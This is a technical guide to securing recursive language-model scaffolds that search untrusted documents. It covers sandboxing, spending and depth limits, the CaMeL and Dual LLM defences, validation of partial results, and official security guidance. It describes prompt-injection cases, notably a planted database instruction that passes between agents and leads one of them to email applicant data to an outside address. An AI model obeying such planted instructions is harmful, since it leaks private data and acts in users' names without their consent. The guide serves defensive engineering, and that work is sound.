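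Fixed types also don't suit every question. No preset list could have contained "Maria Dalmacio" before the pageant run found her. A sub-call could instead return two numbers marking where the name begins and ends in the document, and the broker could copy that passage from the snapshot into the user's answer without the root model reading it. This works for names, dates and clauses, but not for a summary that combines many documents.

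### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Even when text has to flow between models, the model that chooses the actions doesn't have to read it. Willison proposed this separation in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model sees only the user's request and decides what to do, while a quarantined model without tools reads the documents. The quarantined model's replies go into variables that the privileged model can pass along but cannot read.

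CaMeL, from 2025, builds on this idea. The privileged model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before any model has read the untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call. A rule might forbid sending anything derived from private files to an address outside the company. Planted text can influence which existing branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

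In both an RLM and CaMeL, a model writes Python and the documents stay in variables. The decisive difference is that an RLM's root model can `print` text from the documents, read it and then write more code, while CaMeL's privileged model finishes its program before the documents are read. To work like CaMeL, an RLM's root model would have to plan from the question and the manifest alone, and print nothing that came from a document. It could then no longer follow a promising snippet as GPT-5 did in the pageant run, although its plan could include a sub-call for every match.

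Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop when they used it for every agent in a team. On 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of the data's format in advance.

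Their main finding is that a hidden instruction can take effect when one agent protected by CaMeL calls another. In an example with three agents, all using CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The lead agent and the database agent did not follow it because neither one's privileged model saw the text. The lead agent's program then inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as the user's own words and wrote a program that also sent the email.

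The same thing can happen in a recursive scaffold whenever code builds a child's task out of an earlier reply, as the `rlm_query` line in the letter example does. The remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The child's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output. A scaffold could adopt the same form:

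```python
rlm_query(task="Draft a reply to this letter.", data={"letter": notes[412]})
```

The separation holds only if the software tracks where each value came from and enforces the rule. Otherwise, the root model could paste the letter into `task`. The child's root model must also avoid printing the letter.

Averaged over the five models, attack success fell from 12.9% with no defense to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL in each agent used the gap between agents. The 0.0% result is more convincing than a detector's perfect score would be, because it follows from the design. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

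CaMeL doesn't guarantee that a quarantined model's answers are correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* formally analyzes the Dual LLM pattern and shows that planted text can make a quarantined model's answer wrong, and that the program then uses that answer. Without tracking, planted text can also cause a leak. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into its reply, and the unchanged program sends the reply out.

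Tagging each value with its source stops this leak but isn't enough for every program. For example, a program might send "yes" if a document's answer is positive and "no" otherwise. Both words come from the trusted program, so neither is tagged as coming from the document, but the choice between them reveals whether the answer is positive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python makes such tracking difficult, because errors can change which code runs next and code can inspect its own objects. These guarantees require a restricted language and a purpose-built interpreter, and the REPLs in the common RLM libraries provide neither.

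### Permissions to withhold

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their patterns on the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. According to Damianakis and Psounis, many practitioners assume that no model is safe when it has access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A scaffold that searches confidential documents from outside parties can't avoid the first two, so the team has to remove every way to send data out, starting with the network access that egress rules already block.

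| Permission to withhold | What a planted instruction could do with it |
|---|---|
| Network access beyond the broker | Send documents to an outside server |
| Tools that send messages, pay, publish, edit or delete | Act in the user's name |
| Documents the user may not see or the question doesn't need | Copy them into the answer |
| Write access to prompts, label lists, or memory that later runs load | Remain active after the run ends |
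| Starting a child whose task contains document text | Gain a REPL and a model that takes the text for its orders |
| Clickable links and remote images in the final answer | Leak data when the user's browser loads the address |

The first four and the last apply to any scaffold that reads outside documents. Withholding the fifth rules out ordinary recursion at depth 2 and above for untrusted text, unless the scaffold separates tasks from data as multi-CaMeL does. At depth 1, a team can keep the flexibility of an RLM and accept that a hostile document may influence the root model's code, because that code cannot send anything out of its sandbox or damage anything outside it.

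Some products have to act on what they read, for example by filing or answering letters. In these products, the scaffold should finish its run and hand over a result in a fixed form, such as a document number and a label. A separate program with the necessary permission can then act on that result, after a person has approved anything costly or hard to undo. That person should see the exact action and the original document, because the scaffold's explanation of why the action is necessary may come from the attacker.

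The team can test these limits by assuming that an attack has already succeeded. In the first test, it replaces the sub-call model with a stub that returns an unusual but harmless word, then searches for that word in the root model's history, the children's tasks, the cache and the final answer. If every sub-call may return only labels, the word should appear in none of them. In the second test, the team replaces the root model with a stub that writes code to attempt everything in the table, and each attempt should fail. The results don't depend on how well the current model resists planted instructions, so they remain valid when new attacks appear.

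## Checking partial results and the final answer

The controls described so far limit what a run can access, spend and act on, but they don't check its answer. Many wrong answers come from small faults that don't stop the run, and the normal behavior of software libraries hides several of them.

### Errors that look like answers

Suppose a scaffold asks, for each of 1,000 supplier letters, whether it announces a price increase, and 40 of the sub-calls fail. DSPy puts a string beginning with `[ERROR]` in each failed slot. The root model's code then counts the replies:

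```python
increases = sum(r.strip().lower() == "yes" for r in replies)
```

Because an error string isn't "yes", the code counts those 40 letters as not announcing an increase. The run finishes normally and returns a plausible number.

If a model reads the replies instead, it may build a story around the error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in which a logging bug saved a web error page among the material for a news digest. A model turned the page into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine update.

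Running out of turns can be just as hard to notice. In DSPy's source code, the same function returns both submitted answers and those from the extraction step. The documented result has fields for the answer, the turns and the last reasoning, but none for the reason the run stopped. The extraction step also works from the truncated printed output, so it can't return a long list that exists only in a variable.

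A model can also submit the wrong thing. Qwen3-Coder often confused the marker for a written answer with the marker for returning a variable, so a user could receive a variable's name instead of its contents. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also saw models submit a plan as the final answer.

### How errors add up

If an answer needs all $N$ pieces to be right, and each is right with independent probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability

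$$p^N.$$

The 10-million-token corpus in the fixed-plan example had 256 pieces. With 99% accuracy per piece, the chance of a fully correct answer is $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%. Raising that chance to 90% would take 99.96% accuracy per piece, or one error in about 2,400 pieces.

A single wrong partial result can spoil some answers, such as a complete list of contracts with a certain clause or the result of a chain of steps in which each result feeds the next. Yang, Srebro and Li point out that separate contexts give some protection, because the reasoning behind a reply is discarded when the sub-call ends and can't cause errors in other calls. However, a wrong reply still carries its error into any later step that uses it.

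Labeling errors affect counts less, since a missed letter and a wrongly included one cancel out. If 300 of the 1,000 letters announce an increase and the model mislabels 1% of each kind, the code will count about 304 on average, give or take three, even though the chance that all 1,000 labels are right is about one in 23,000. But if just five letters announce an increase, the same error rate produces a count of about 15, because nearly all the errors are wrongly included letters. A single large error can distort an average. Among 1,000 invoices averaging $1,000, reading one $1,000 invoice as $100,000 raises the average by about 10%.

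These calculations assume that errors are independent, but sub-calls usually share a model and a prompt. Suppose an ambiguous question makes every reply wrong in 1% of runs and none wrong in the others. Each piece is still right 99% of the time, but the whole answer is right in 99% of runs instead of 8%. In the other 1%, the errors don't cancel, and a count can be far off.

Repeated readings also help less when errors are correlated. If errors were independent, reading each of the 256 pieces three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of a correct final answer from 8% to about 93%. If half the errors came from passages that the model misreads every time, the same procedure would raise it to only about 27%.

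### Checking each reply

The broker should return a status with every reply, separate from the text, so that code doesn't process a failure as data. *terraphim_rlm 1.20.5*, the Docs.rs documentation for a Rust RLM library, lists distinct errors for exceeding the token, time and depth limits. Replies that reach their length limit need a status too, because a list that was cut off can look complete. Strands Agents, a library for building agents, raises an error in this case and attaches the unfinished text.

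Each label should include its item's number. One published RLM function prompts the model for one category per line and splits the reply at the line breaks. If the model skips a line and the code matches labels to questions by position, every later label in the batch is assigned to the wrong question. Wu found this weakness in a parser that expected a fixed number of lines per item. In the run over 3,182 questions, Qwen3-Coder's code added the full batch size to its tally of processed questions, regardless of how many labels the model returned.

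A short function can catch missing, repeated and invalid labels:

```python
def accept(sent, rows):
    found = {i: [] for i in sent}
    for row in rows:
        if row["id"] in found and row["label"] in LABELS:
            found[row["id"]].append(row["label"])
    good = {i: v[0] for i, v in found.items() if len(v) == 1}
    return good, [i for i in sent if i not in good]
```

The second value lists the items to retry. Items that fail again should appear in the final result as unread.

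The final answer also needs a type check. DSPy compares each submitted field with its declared type and, if they don't match, asks the model to try again. This would catch a plan submitted in place of a number, but not an incorrect number.

### Recording what the run read

A document should count toward coverage only if models received all of its text and returned valid replies. A keyword search or a snippet isn't enough. The broker can record coverage reliably if it inserts the document text itself, as in the stricter design described earlier. If the root model's code pastes in the text, the broker has to match each prompt against the snapshot.

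In the run over 3,182 questions, the published counting step covered at most 1,020 (32%), although the model had been told not to estimate. The answer was still correct because the model only had to say which of two categories was more common. If the task had asked for an exact count, the result would have been far too low, and the user could not have told from the answer.

Nobody knows in advance how many relevant documents a search should find, but a team can estimate how many it missed by having a model read a random sample of the rejected documents. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, probably less than 1% of the rejected documents are relevant. In a corpus of 1,000, that could still be several documents, so the team can't conclude from the sample that, for example, the search found the only article about a pageant.

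### Checking quotations and totals

Each sub-call that reports a fact should also return a short quotation and the number of the document it comes from. Software can then search the snapshot for the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing, without another model call. This check would probably have exposed the nuclear magic numbers that DeepSeek v3.2 listed from memory in *Think, But Don't Overthink*.

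A genuine quotation can still mislead. The words "prices will rise" could come from "We do not believe that prices will rise", so the reviewer needs at least the whole sentence. A model can do this review, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that models sometimes accept partial evidence as full proof or add unstated requirements.

Plain code should compute every total from the accepted labels, and the final answer should take the number from the stored variable. Code can also test a filter by counting the items that meet a condition and those that fail it, then checking that the two counts add up to the total. Suppose 300 letters come from overseas suppliers, and the code counts those that also announce an increase. If a misspelled field name makes the code ignore the second condition, it counts all 300. It also counts 300 when it looks for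 overseas letters that don't announce an increase, so the two counts add up to 600 instead of 300.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) applies this test to outside databases, where ignored filters are common. Of the 15 public research databases examined, 11 answered at least one faulty request with a plausible but wrong result. The test can't detect a mislabeled letter, because moving a letter from one count to the other doesn't change the sum.

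### Withholding a result that fails

Telling the model that a check failed is not enough. Dip and colleagues gave seven open-weight models counting tasks in which the database returned wrong numbers, and compared several responses to a failed check:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn the model and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
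| Withhold the number | 1.7% |

The models often detected the warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. Letting the models give no answer helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the number worked for all seven models, and it also cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% for three versions of GPT-5.6.

These results come from faults the check was designed to catch. On new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The method also mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. When a quarter of tasks had faults, it answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 25% without the check.

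For a recursive scaffold, trusted software outside the sandbox should run the checks and control what reaches the user. The team should also test each check with deliberate faults. Wu discovered 67 checks that had run empty commands for months without anyone noticing. A stub model can return an error, skip a label, invent a quotation or stop halfway through a reply, and the software should reject each of these results.

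### How much a second reading catches

Models are poor at finding their own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study of 14 open models in which 64.5% of errors remained after the model checked its own work, even though the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. By default, DSPy uses the same model for the root and the sub-calls, so a second opinion requested from inside the REPL usually comes from the model that made the mistake.

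More checks of the same kind soon stop helping. If a checker can't see a share $b$ of the errors and catches each of the others with probability $c$ per attempt, the share left after $j$ independent attempts is

$$b + (1-b)(1-c)^j.$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$, one check leaves 65% of the errors, five leave 32%, and adding more never brings the share below 30%.

A different model should miss different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, leaving 65 undetected. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because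 many of its reviews were in English while the automatic scoring looked for Korean keywords.

Even models from different developers share some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. Song cites its finding that, on one set of benchmarks, two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Both results can hold because models can fail on mostly different questions and still tend to give the same wrong answer when they fail on the same one.

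Reviewers do better on narrow, structured questions than on judging whether a whole task succeeded. In *Opt-Verifier* (2026), which checks LLM-written mathematical models of optimization problems, two kinds of check found between 67% and 95% of errors, depending on the type. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that nearly half the failed runs on simulated airline and retail tasks ended with the agent claiming success. The best model judge scored an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, partly because confident closing messages misled the judges. A reviewer should therefore get the source passage and the claim, but not the root model's account of its work.

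The team can use a second model efficiently by sending it a random sample of pieces without the first model's replies. If the models disagree on 10 of 200 pieces, this suggests that their error rates add up to at least about 5%. People should settle the disagreements and also check some of the matching replies, since both models may have made the same error.

### When a limit stops the run

Narrative's *max iterations exceeded*, a page in a data platform's documentation, describes an explicit error when an agent reaches its turn limit. Docs.rs' *codetether-agent 4.6.2*, the documentation for a coding agent, labels each RLM run as converged, exhausted, failed or aborted. An exhausted run still returns its partial result for the calling program to handle. This design is better than DSPy's unlabeled fallback, provided the calling program checks the label.

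Whether a partial answer is useful depends on the question:

| Question | What an unfinished run can return |
|---|---|
| Does any contract contain this clause? | "Yes", with the quotation, but never "no" |
| How many letters announce an increase? | A range |
| Which contracts expire this year? | An incomplete list and the unread documents |
| Which bid is cheapest? | The cheapest so far, marked as provisional |
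| May the software make this payment? | A refusal |

For a count, simple arithmetic gives the range. If the run read 800 of 1,000 letters and found 240 increases, the total lies between 240 and 440, assuming the labels are correct. The software may estimate 300 only if it read the letters in random order. If they were sorted by date or supplier, the unread letters could contain a very different share of increases. A suitable answer would be: "Incomplete: 800 of 1,000 letters read. Between 240 and 440 announce an increase. The run reached its sub-call limit."

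Refusing to return a partial answer is right when the unread part could reverse the answer and the user can't allow for that, or when another program will act on the result automatically. Refusal is also the safer default when the software can't determine how much the run covered. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that runs stopped by a limit are still scored, but "nearly always as 'incorrect'". Those tests usually require a finished task, so this is weak evidence about partial counts, but it is a good reason to distrust a complete-looking answer from an unfinished run.

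### The run record

A reviewer needs a record of how the run reached its answer. A shortened entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "question": "How many letters announce a price increase?",
  "snapshot": "supplier-letters, version 14",
  "models": {"root": "name and version", "sub": "name and version"},
  "turns": [{"code": "...", "output": "..."}],
  "sub_calls": [{"document": "letter-0412", "status": "ok",
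                 "prompt": "...", "reply": "yes", "cost": 0.002}],
  "total_cost": 1.73,
  "limits_reached": ["sub-calls"],
  "stopped": "limit",
  "coverage": {"read": 800, "required": 1000},
  "answer": "between 240 and 440"
}
```

The snapshot version identifies the manifest and therefore the exact text of every document. The record should also include the software version, the limits in force and the result of each check.

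Existing libraries record part of this. The library described in *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* can save a run's settings, turns and sub-calls, but only if the developer passes it a logger. DSPy returns the reasoning, code and output of each turn, so a sub-call's reply appears there only if the code printed it. The broker has to record the rest outside the sandbox, so that model-written code can't change it.

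A reviewer can use this record to trace a wrong total to a misread letter, a bug in the code or a failed batch. The reviewer can also rerun the code with the saved replies, which needs no model calls and gives the same result unless the code depends on something the record doesn't hold, such as random numbers or the time. Asking the models again is less reliable because they may reply differently. The record can't fully explain why the root model wrote a particular piece of code, since the reasoning it printed may be incomplete.

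Somebody has to read these records before a user complains. In Wu's system, people looking at the output found about 70% of the silent failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents. The 70% figure comes from one assistant with one operator, but it supports reading a few finished runs every week.

Logging the prompts creates a considerable privacy risk because they contain the documents. If a run sends the whole 33-million-character corpus from the pageant example to sub-calls, its log holds a second copy of the corpus. Someone who isn't allowed to open a contract could then read it in the log, and a document the company has deleted could remain there for years.

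The broker can avoid most of this copying by storing document numbers and passage positions instead of text, since the snapshot already holds the original. Replies, printed output and code can still contain names and confidential facts, so the log needs the same access rules as the most sensitive document in the run. The team can delete this text after a few weeks and keep the records of costs, limits, coverage and why each run stopped for longer. Once the text is deleted, a reviewer can still see that a run read 800 letters and stopped at its limit, but can no longer check how it labeled a particular letter.

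## The combined checklist and which parts are established practice

The table below lists 23 controls in an order a team can work through, from choosing a recursion depth to recording the finished run. A control is established if recognized guidance recommends it and ordinary tools commonly provide it, available if tools offer it but leave it optional or implement it unevenly, and proposed if only research or argument supports it. Tools include operating systems and container platforms as well as RLM libraries, so a sandbox counts as established even though the best-known RLM library leaves it off by default.

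| Control | What it prevents | Who enforces it | Test that shows it works | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest depth that does well on the team's own questions | Cost and errors from needless recursion | The team, through the depth setting | Every option answers the same questions more than once | Proposed |
| Sandbox outside the scaffold's process | Code reading or damaging the host | Host | Code can't find a phrase planted on the host | Established |
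| Separate kernel for the sandbox | Escape through a flaw in a shared kernel | Host | A capable model tries to escape, under supervision, and fails | Available |
| Egress to the broker only | Documents leaving the sandbox | Network rules outside the sandbox | Connections and name lookups to a team server fail | Established |
| Read-only corpus with only this user's documents | Leaks between users, altered files | Host | Writes fail, and a search for a phrase from another user's documents finds nothing | Established |
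| Keys kept out of the sandbox | Stolen keys | Broker | A search of variables and files finds no key | Available |
| Fresh sandbox with memory, disk and process limits | Leftover data, an exhausted machine | Host | Files from the last run are gone, and an oversized variable stops only its own sandbox | Established |
| Depth and turn limits | Runaway nesting, endless turns | Scaffold or broker | A stub that never finishes stops at the limit | Established |
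| One call allowance for the whole tree | Loops, and calls that multiply across levels | Broker | A loop of 10,000 calls reaches the stub only as often as the limit allows | Available |
| Money caps per run, user and day | Large bills | Broker, backed by the provider's limit | Calls stop at each cap | Available |
| Reserving each call's maximum cost | Parallel calls that overshoot a cap | Broker | Of 20 simultaneous $0.40 calls under a $3 cap, seven reach the stub | Proposed |
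| Run deadline and stop order | Runs that nobody can end | Broker and host | After a stop order, the stub receives nothing and no sandbox remains | Available |
| Checks on extracted text | Hidden, missing or garbled text | Ingestion software | The software flags files with known faults | Proposed |
| Signed manifest and an independent list of documents | Missing, added or altered documents | Loader | The loader refuses a changed document, a missing one and an old snapshot | Available |
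| Injection detector | Simple planted instructions | Ingestion software | It flags known attacks and few ordinary documents | Established |
| Fixed answer types | Planted text spreading between models | Broker | An unusual word from the stub appears nowhere else in the run | Proposed |
| Separate task and data for child REPLs (depth 2 and above) | Planted text becoming a child's task | Broker or a special interpreter | The software rejects a task that contains document text | Proposed |
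| No tools that act, and human approval for costly actions | Harmful actions on an attacker's behalf | Host and a separate program | A stub root model attempts each forbidden action and fails | Established |
| Status and item number with every reply | Failed calls that look like answers | Broker | The software rejects an error, a skipped label and a reply cut short | Available |
| Checks on quotations and totals | Invented facts, wrong sums | Trusted software outside the sandbox | An invented quotation fails | Proposed |
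| Coverage record, and withholding of failed results | Partial reading that looks complete | Trusted software outside the sandbox | A run that stops early lists its unread documents | Proposed |
| Second reading of a sample | Mistakes that software can't detect | The team, with another model or a person | Reviewers find errors that the team planted | Available |
| Run record outside the sandbox | Wrong answers that nobody can trace | Broker | Sandbox code can't change it, and replaying it gives the same answer | Available |

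A grade shows how widely people accept a control, which can differ from how well it works. Injection detectors are graded as established because official guidance recommends them and many companies offer them, but attackers who adapt to them usually succeed. Fixed answer types are graded only as proposed, but they keep planted text from reaching the root model, however persuasive the text is. A team that adopted only the established controls would have a well-isolated machine but hardly any protection against wrong answers.

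### What official and professional guidance recommends

The main texts on securing AI agents make recommendations, some firmer than others. A team has to follow them only if a contract, a regulator or its own company requires it.

OWASP (2026) released its current Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3. Its entry on unbounded consumption is the closest to the limits in the checklist. The previous version, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, recommended limits on input size, user quotas, timeouts, restricted network access, and caps on queued and total actions, but didn't mention recursion. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, the new version recommends hard spending caps, cost controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers that limit recursion depth and loops. A circuit breaker is software that halts an agent once its activity crosses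 a threshold. Citadelo also recommends limiting fan-out, the number of operations that one request sets off. These recommendations are the clearest support for depth limits and a shared call allowance, though they don't include a number for either.

Prompt injection is still first on the list. OWASP now advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and to limit what a fooled model can do. Containment in a recursive scaffold takes the same approach. But Citadelo also reports a recommendation to avoid open-ended tools altogether, including any that run arbitrary code, and an RLM can't follow that literally. To comply, a team has to use a fixed plan instead. If it keeps the RLM, it can argue that its sandbox serves the same purpose, since the code can reach only the broker, but it should document this as an exception.

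OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agentic applications, in which a model acts through tools and keeps memory between sessions. Its main principle is least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task needs. This principle supports using the lowest adequate recursion depth. Measuring accuracy at each depth comes from research, so the checklist still lists that control as proposed.

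The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, from an industry association, mentions recursion only to recommend blocking "recursive or runaway agents". An RLM at depth 1 can comply because its sub-calls go to plain models that can't take actions. At depth 2 or more, it complies only if the advice applies only to uncontrolled recursion.

The broadest text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends isolating agents, denying them write access to logs, validating inputs, granting minimal privileges, and setting resource limits that interrupt long-running tasks. People should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also advises confirming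 critical facts against several sources and showing where the key parts of a response came from. An agent that is unsure should by default stop and refer the matter to a person.

The guidance sets no recursion limit, but it addresses some of the same risks. It warns that agents may start sub-agents and follow long chains of delegation that operators can't see. In one scenario, a small flaw makes agents repeatedly hand off vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. The guidance recommends forbidding unapproved delegation unless each grant has an expiry time and a record. A broker can meet this recommendation at depth 2 by giving every child a token that expires with the run and recording which parent started it.

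Its most restrictive recommendation is that organizations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A scaffold that searches confidential contracts falls outside that recommendation even if it passes every test in the checklist. Management should decide whether to deploy it knowing about the conflict, because engineers can't remove it with better settings. In a July follow-up, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for logging and a way to halt agents.

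The US standards agency NIST is developing several texts. In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, NIST asked for evidence to inform future voluntary guidelines. NIST (2026) also lists a project on control overlays, which adapt existing security controls to AI systems. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in "super intelligence" training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

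Several of the practices reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* fit a recursive scaffold well. Operators should restrict network access to a strict list and route it through a monitored gateway, which is the broker's role. They should also use single-use infrastructure where possible and test their controls before deploying them. After an incident, they should confirm that logging, egress rules and shutdown work before restarting any agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Neither article mentions a limit on recursion.

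The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to deployers. Their definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, so an RLM that obeyed an instruction planted in a supplier's letter wouldn't count. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticizes both choices. It also points out that the recommended monitoring leaves out identities and access tokens. The broker partly fills this gap because it identifies each REPL by its own token.

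These texts reflect expert judgment more than measurements of what works. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that a community vote determined three quarters of the new ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents determined the rest. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, which OWASP attributes to defenders' efforts against it. Misinformation, which covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions, ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote. Public vulnerability databases are not a representative sample, but the mismatch is still concerning because none of the checklist's controls on partial results and final answers is established practice.

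### General practice and practice specific to scaffolds

Five of the seven established controls are general computing practices that predate LLMs: the sandbox, egress rules, minimal read-only access, fresh machines with resource limits, and human approval for costly actions. A company's security staff can usually apply and review these with their existing tools. Spending caps, deadlines, signed manifests and logs also come from general practice, but RLM libraries provide them so unevenly that a team may have to add them itself.

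Injection detectors and fixed answer types are useful in any LLM application that reads untrusted text. The controls specific to recursion are the choice of depth, the depth limit, the allowance shared by the whole tree, and the separation of task and data for child REPLs. The coverage record also matters more than usual here, because no single model reads the whole input. Of these, only the depth limit is established practice, and OWASP did not name it until August 2026. Reviewers have no outside standard for the others, so they have to rely on the team's own test results.

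### A deployment with 20,000 documents

Suppose a company has 20,000 documents averaging 5,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, and its staff ask 200 questions a day. The scaffold runs at depth 1 and allows 400 sub-calls per run, each with up to 50,000 tokens of text. Sub-calls cost an assumed $0.25 per million input tokens. The broker caps spending at $8 per run and $600 per day.

A run that uses all 400 sub-calls can read 400 × 50,000 = 20 million tokens, which is at most 20% of the corpus. The input alone costs $5. Reading the whole corpus would take 2,000 sub-calls and cost $25 for input.

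| | Search first, then read 1,000 documents | Largest ordinary run | Full read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-calls | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Tokens read | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Share of the corpus | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Input cost per question | $1.25 | $5 | $25 |
| Input cost for 200 questions | $250 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

If every question uses the same option, only the first option fits the daily cap, so the team has to search first or approve a larger run.

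At the speed of the pageant run, a keyword search here should take about two seconds. If it finds every relevant document, coverage is complete even though the run reads only 5% of the corpus. Checking a random sample of 300 of the 19,000 rejected documents takes 30 more sub-calls and costs less than 40 cents. Even if none of the 300 is relevant, the search could have missed 190 relevant documents. That is acceptable for a general overview but not for a list of every contract with a dangerous clause.

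Some questions require reading every document, such as how many contain a clause that no keyword identifies. If an ordinary run read 4,000 documents and found 300 with the clause, the total could be anywhere from 300 to 16,300. Before starting a full read, the software should calculate the cost from the manifest and ask a person to approve it. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends manual approval for high-cost actions. At five times the usual cap, a full read would cost $40, and 15 of them would use up the daily budget. Full reads therefore need their own budget so that they don't lock out ordinary users.

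### How the controls affect one another

Raising only one limit may achieve little. If the team allows 2,000 sub-calls but leaves the money cap at $8, input costs alone stop the run after 640 sub-calls, with 32% of the corpus read. Longer replies also use up the budget. At that input price, 400 full sub-calls cost $5 before any output. If the sub-call model's output costs $2 per million tokens, replies of up to 1,000 tokens add at most $0.80. If the root model's input costs $1.25 per million, 30 root turns that add 2,500 tokens each cost about $1.36. The total is $7.16, which leaves 84 cents for the root model's output and any extra calls. With replies of 4,000 tokens, the total would be $9.56, so the money cap could stop the run before the call limit did.

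**Retries** reduce coverage if the broker counts them, and can push the cost over the cap if it doesn't. If the broker counts every attempt and 10% fail, 400 attempts return 360 replies, and the run reads 18% of the corpus instead of 20%. If half fail, it reads 10%. The cost can still reach $5 if the provider charges for failed attempts. With two uncounted retries per sub-call, input alone could cost $15, nearly twice the cap.

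**Timeouts** can end sub-calls before they start. Suppose the code submits all 400 at once, the broker forwards eight at a time, and each takes 25 seconds. The batch would take about 21 minutes. A ten-minute deadline for the run would cut it off after 192 replies, with less than 10% of the corpus read.

A two-minute limit per call can do even more damage if the timer starts when the code submits the call. After two minutes, 32 sub-calls have finished, eight are in progress and 360 are waiting, so 368 expire. If the broker deducted all 400 from the allowance when it accepted them, the code can't try again, and the run has read 1.6% of the corpus. The broker should start each timer when it forwards the call, and credit the allowance for any call that never started. Forwarding 20 at a time would shorten the batch to about eight minutes but send 2.4 million tokens a minute. If this exceeds the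 provider's rate limit, more calls fail and the retries begin again.

Protecting against planted instructions also uses up the call allowance. If every document gets its own sub-call, 400 sub-calls read only 400 documents, or 2% of the corpus. Reading just the flagged documents one at a time could also use all 400 sub-calls before the run reached any others, because a detector with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 400 harmless documents in this corpus. The team can allow 4,000 single-document sub-calls for nearly the same money, since they carry the same 20 million tokens of text as 400 larger ones. Repeating 500 tokens of instructions in each adds 50 cents.

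Memory can also run out. This corpus takes between 0.4 and 1.6 gigabytes in Python, so the two-gigabyte limit that was more than enough for the pageant corpus might not leave room for a second copy.

Testing each limit separately won't reveal these effects. The team should also run the stub models with every limit switched on, realistic delays and a 10% failure rate, then check which limit stops the run and how much of the corpus the scaffold has read by then. The scaffold's answer should also include the amount read.

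### A private prototype

A developer trying out a scaffold alone, on public or invented documents, can leave out much of the checklist. They don't need per-user caps or a signed manifest, and a plain list of hashes is enough to detect a changed file. Fixed answer types can wait as long as nothing in the corpus comes from an outsider with a reason to attack.

The developer still needs a sandbox to guard against accidents, but an ordinary container or DSPy's default interpreter is enough at this stage. The code should have no access to the home directory and no network access except to the broker. A low limit on calls, a maximum recursion depth of 1 and prepaid credit without automatic top-ups keep a bug from becoming expensive.

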